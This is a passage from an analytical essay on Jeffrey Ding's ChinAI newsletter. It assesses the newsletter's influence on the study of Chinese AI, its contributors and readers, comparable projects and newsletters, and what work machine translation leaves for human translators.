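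The mix does no harm as long as readers can tell which is which, and in issue 360 they easily could. Telling them apart is harder in an ordinary issue, where Ding picks the article and writes the takeaways, though readers can usually check the takeaways against his full translation.

Readers seem to enjoy the opinions. Issue 360 had 68 likes in early June 2026, while no other issue since early March had more than 28. The following week Ding returned to his usual kind of subject, with an issue on Huawei's software for programming its AI chips.

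## What has ChinAI done for the field, and can others still copy it?

Field-building means giving a research area more people, shared sources, standards and readers, rather than adding one's own findings. There is good evidence that ChinAI has given the study of Chinese AI useful sources and an outlet for new contributors. Its effect on decisions by officials and companies is much less clear. Others can still copy the format, but there are now more newsletters on Chinese AI, and machine translation does part of the work.

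### A free archive

Anyone can search ChinAI's past issues for free, so a researcher who doesn't read Chinese can look up what a Chinese white paper or engineer said about a subject.

The best evidence that people use the archive is the China x AI Reference List, which grew out of a six-week discussion group in 2023. ChinAI issue 258, *Is translation already dead in the AI era?*, recommended the 32-page list in early 2024. Volunteers updated the list in 2025, and the new version includes at least five issues of ChinAI. One is a 2019 translation of an interview with the AI ethicist Yi Zeng, which the volunteers still found worth recommending six years later.

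Contributors, rather than Ding, did the main work on three of those five issues. Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), translated the Zeng interview. Saad Siddiqui tracked the changes between drafts of a proposed AI law, and he and Shao Heng did the same for a security standard. The list isn't fully independent evidence, though, because Siddiqui helped compile it and Ding commented on drafts.

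### Contributors and checkers

Ding turned to contributors partly because he could no longer manage the workload alone. By late 2019, "a good chunk" of subscription fees went to them, according to ChinAI issue 73.

That issue is a good example of what they added. An anonymous contributor attended the Beijing Academy of AI's conference, along with about 1,500 other people, and sent Ding notes, extracts from speeches and translated slides. Ding probably couldn't have gathered this from his usual reading. The contributor also reported that Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen was building a code-sharing website in case the United States cut off access to GitHub, which programmers worldwide use. The contributor doubted that it would succeed, since researchers want to use the same tools as their collaborators. Ding was more positive about the laboratory in his comments because it gave universities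 and small companies access to computing power.

Readers couldn't judge an anonymous contributor's expertise or interests, but they could check much of the report against the speeches and slides.

Contributing can also give a newcomer public work to show. In September 2025 Lily Li, who had recently finished a doctorate in theoretical computer science, translated and analysed the feature for ChinAI issue 328, *The Cold Reality for Chinese AI Start-ups*. Ding lightly edited her analysis and told readers that she was moving into AI safety. She had already decided to move, so this isn't evidence that ChinAI recruited her, but the newsletter put her work in front of thousands of people who follow the subject.

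Ding once hoped to have an editor for every issue, and specialists did check issue 61. Readers now do some of that work after publication. The week before Li's issue, Ding published a translation that raised a question about a 90% target in China's AI+ initiative. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked several contacts whether the target applied to the whole economy or only to six priority sectors. Ding pointed readers to Sheehan's comments in the next issue. Such checking is valuable, but it depends on the right person happening to read the issue.

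### Readers in government, research and the press

In *Public engagement*, Ding lists two hearings of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in 2019 and 2023, and a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on AI in September 2023. The newsletter was part of how he presented himself to officials. The commission's 2019 witness biography of him mentioned it and gave its subscriber count.

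At least one Chinese document reached the commission because Ding had translated it. In Tech Buzz China's webinar *China AI with Jeff Ding* (2020), he explained that he had translated an entire white paper on open-source AI software, which was the source of the 66% figure in his 2019 testimony. The white paper described China's dependence on American software as a key weakness, so the commission could hear what Chinese experts thought was wrong with their own industry.

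Ding also used the newsletter in his standard ten-point presentation to policymakers in Washington. To show that some Chinese companies are closer to the state than others, he drew on a recent issue about CloudWalk, one of China's four big facial recognition start-ups. According to the article, CloudWalk was the most "national" of the four because much of its money came from state funds, while others had foreign investors.

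In both cases Ding brought the material to officials himself. Clear cases of other people citing ChinAI in official documents are harder to find. For example, the China researcher Kyle Chan's written testimony to a House committee in April 2026 linked to DigiChina's translation of China's 2017 AI plan and to CSET's page on the AI+ initiative. A witness who wants to quote a government plan needs its text, and ChinAI has always specialised in the less official writing that those projects leave out. Officials may read ChinAI for background without citing it.

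ChinaFile's short author biography of Ding describes his subscribers as including "the field's leading policymakers, scholars, and journalists", but doesn't name any of them.

There is more public evidence from researchers and writers. TechNode republished Ding's first yearly review for its own readers. In November 2022 Ding recommended a CSET report on China's AI workforce, and CSET noted the mention on its news page in *A Critique of Health Codes as the Digital Leviathan* (2022). The newsletter's name has also spread a little. Interconnected's *ChinAI Mood* (2026) uses "ChinAI" to mean AI in China generally, and credits Ding's "inimitable and namesake newsletter".

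### Other projects doing similar work

Others were translating Chinese AI policy into English before Ding started ChinAI. DigiChina published its full translation of the State Council's AI plan in 2017, the year before ChinAI's first issue. DigiChina was then part of New America, a Washington think tank, and is now at Stanford. Its site still has an author page for Ding, *Jeffrey Ding*.

CSET works on a larger scale. Ding was affiliated with the centre when he spoke to Wiblin and Harris in 2019, and it was then trying to build an automated, "industrial scale" system for translating Chinese material. He told McKinsey Global Institute that by early 2021 CSET's reports on Chinese AI came with as many as 30 pages of translated excerpts.

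ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology, has chosen to expand. ChinaTalk (2025) announced plans for a think tank. It already had two full-time employees and planned to have at least five by the middle of the year, with funding from advertisers and philanthropic funders. Ding has instead kept ChinAI small. In issue 258, he compared his translations to the soup noodles at a "hole-in-the-wall shop" and asked readers to remind him not to get too big.

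These projects share people and recommend one another's work, so their effects are difficult to separate. Ding told McKinsey that English-language coverage of Chinese AI had improved, but he didn't claim the credit for ChinAI. He pointed to news outlets such as Protocol, Quartz and Reuters, and cited a CSET analysis which found that a smaller share of news articles now presented AI as a competition between countries.

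### Why the effect is hard to measure

About 17,000 people subscribe to ChinAI, but we can't tell from that whether anyone has made a different decision because of it. To estimate its effect on decisions, we would also need to know what would have happened without the newsletter. DigiChina or CSET might well have translated an important white paper eventually. They probably wouldn't have translated an article about defects in knives, but an official is also less likely to have acted on that article. ChinAI may therefore have added the most on subjects where its effect is hardest to trace.

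Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, faced a similar problem with his Alignment Newsletter. He started it in April 2018, within weeks of ChinAI's launch, to summarise new research on how to make AI systems do what people intend. After a year, he tried to estimate whether it was worth the time.

The time Shah spent was fairly easy to estimate, at about 15 hours per issue. He would have done some of the reading anyway, but he estimated that he spent 300 to 400 hours over the year only because the newsletter existed, about half of the total.

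Shah had much more trouble working out the benefits. The newsletter had 889 subscribers, and slightly more than half opened a typical issue. But he thought only 100 to 200 people in the field could have subscribed, so most of his readers had to be from outside it. He looked up 25 subscribers at random. He had met eight and heard of two more, but he usually couldn't tell why the others had signed up. Readers rarely commented on the content, so he also asked them to fill in a survey.

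Shah guessed his newsletter was worth it, mostly because people in the field kept thanking him, but he thought there was a real chance it wasn't. He decided the benefit to his own reputation would not have justified the hours.

Thanks from readers are weak evidence, since people who got nothing from a newsletter rarely write to say so. Still, Shah's estimate is more careful than a subscriber count. Ding has nearly twenty times as many subscribers as Shah had then, so he probably knows even less about who most of them are. He could ask readers to name a report, course or decision in which they had used a particular translation. Even a few dozen answers would be more informative than another thousand subscribers.

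### Ding's advice to people who want to copy him

Ding told Wiblin and Harris that the ChinAI model of regularly translating the best Chinese research and analysis on a subject "can be applied to basically every domain". He had thought about doing it for Chinese scholarship on international relations, which appears in journals, blogs and WeChat accounts. He also suggested cybersecurity and the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. In his own area, he thought too few people covered how the Chinese public thinks about technology, because most writing on technology and nationalism is about governments.

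The audience doesn't need to be large. Ding experimented with a ChinAI podcast for about "50 government bureaucrats" who wanted to study AI policy in depth. He suggested that if 50 people think you have something interesting to say, it is worth working out how to say it well. This is good advice for someone who wants to influence policy, since 50 officials who work on a problem can do more about it than thousands of casual readers, but it is less helpful for anyone who needs an income from subscriptions.

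Ding also said that "you can't just study China in a vacuum" and that a specialist should know about Russia, Southeast Asia and the United States as well. He was less strict about Mandarin, which he recommended to people who already knew some or enjoyed learning languages. He knew others who did good work by reading and combining the best English analysis.

Wiblin wondered if there were already too many newsletters. Ding began to agree, but then pointed out that people had said the same about podcasts a couple of years earlier, and new ones kept appearing. Wiblin thought podcasts had survived by becoming more specialised.

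Saturation is a bigger problem now, at least for Chinese AI. A student who started a general newsletter on the subject today would compete with ChinaTalk, Interconnected and several others. CNA, an American research organisation, publishes *The China AI and Autonomy Report* every two weeks, covering security, the economy and politics. AI Under Heaven is written by an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute who has training in coding, lived in Beijing for three years and spent two more writing another newsletter, China Chatbot.

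Ding's first audience was about ten friends. Starting that small could still work for a subject with few English sources, such as Chinese farming technology or hospital software. But a beginner in Chinese AI would probably do better to contribute to an existing newsletter first, as Li did.

### What is left for a human translator?

Ding used machine translation from the beginning. He noticed a big jump in its quality in 2016, which he attributed to Google Translate's switch to neural networks. The question is how much work remains once the machine's draft needs little correction.

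Issue 258 featured an essay by a professional translator for the *Financial Times*'s Chinese site. She found ChatGPT useful for suggesting natural Chinese expressions, which she used to ask her sister, who studies linguistics, to do. It was less good at poetry. When she asked for words that meant "imitation" or "repetition" and rhymed with *yin*, none of its first six suggestions rhymed. She eventually changed the rhyme scheme herself.

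Her best example came from an online argument in which somebody insisted that growing up with two languages makes children slower to speak. When the translator asked for proof, the other person posted the abstract of an academic paper, which reported "limited evidence to suggest that" this was true. In academic English, the phrase means that the evidence is too weak to support the conclusion, but the other person had understood it to mean that there was some evidence, though not much.

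The translator then put the sentence into Google Translate and ChatGPT, and both made the same mistake, translating it as roughly "there was evidence, with some limits". Both translations were fluent and followed the English closely, but they made a paper that had failed to find good evidence seem to support the claim. A reader who saw only the Chinese would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

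This example is one sentence, translated from English into Chinese in early 2024. AI has since improved enough that the strongest current models would probably get it right. The example is more useful for showing what kind of mistake to look for than for estimating how often machines make it.

A related problem is that phrases in official Chinese texts can have a special meaning in Communist Party ideology. The 2025 update of the China x AI Reference List still warned readers that machine translation won't explain why an official chose a particular word. Ding had similar trouble with a term in the 2017 AI plan, which he eventually translated as "gross output". He recognised it as a manufacturing indicator, which helped persuade him that manufacturing was a driving force behind the plan.

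A good translation can also leave out something that Chinese readers know. Issue 184, on older programmers, explained that the usual Chinese term for a big technology company, *dachang*, also means "big factory". In ChinAI's summary, a Chinese academic connected the term with work that had become as repetitive as an assembly line. An English reader who saw only "big tech company" would miss the comparison.

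The source itself can also be wrong. The article in issue 328 reported that Chinese AI companies had raised 597 billion yuan, or $82 billion, in the first half of 2025. One reader checked CB Insights, the data provider the article cited, and found a figure of $1.9 billion. Another provider's figure was 45 billion yuan for the year up to 22 September. The reader also checked Li's translation against the Chinese original and found it accurate.

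The mistake matters to the article's argument. *The Realities of AI Start-ups in 2025*, a translation posted on the online forum LessWrong, compares the boom with 2015 and suggests that total investment may now be higher. Chinese technology start-ups raised about 178 billion yuan in 2015. If the lower figure of 45 billion is right, AI companies had by late September raised only about a quarter of that. A few minutes of checking the cited data exposed the mistake, which a better translation would not have fixed.

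Choosing what to read takes judgement too. At the 2020 webinar, Ding showed a ranking of promising AI companies by Leiphone, a Chinese technology site. He picked out Ultrapower, a 20-year-old company he had never heard of, whereas most of the audience would have looked for famous names. He chose it because it appeared twice and made software for running other companies' internal operations. He was interested in productivity, so this seemed more important to him than a face-swapping app.

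AI can do much of this work too. A current model could search hundreds of Chinese articles for companies like Ultrapower, explain *dachang* or compare a funding figure with a database, if somebody thought to ask. Human translators have a clearer advantage when the information isn't online, as when Sheehan asked his contacts about the 90% target or the anonymous contributor went to the conference. They may also know better what their readers tend to misunderstand. Shah thought opinions were probably the most important feature of his own newsletter and helped explain ChinAI's success.

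The essay in issue 258 compared AI translation to McDonald's and the best human translators to chefs at three-Michelin-star restaurants. Translators with average skills would have to either improve or combine translation with something else. Ding, a political scientist who translates, already does the second, which is probably the more realistic choice for most people who want to copy him.

Ding expected to be of no use once the language asymmetry was gone, but machine translation won't necessarily end it, because the asymmetry is partly about what people want to read. Within a year of the Alignment Newsletter's first issue, a volunteer named Xiaohu Zhu was translating it into Chinese. English speakers can now get a readable version of almost any Chinese article in seconds, but most will never open the Chinese tech news site Leiphone. Somebody still has to persuade them that a particular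 article is worth reading.

Ding learned from having to correct Google's draft translations, so better machine translation could make the format less useful to the person who writes it. A newcomer could publish a nearly perfect English draft without looking at the original, and would then learn little more than their subscribers do.
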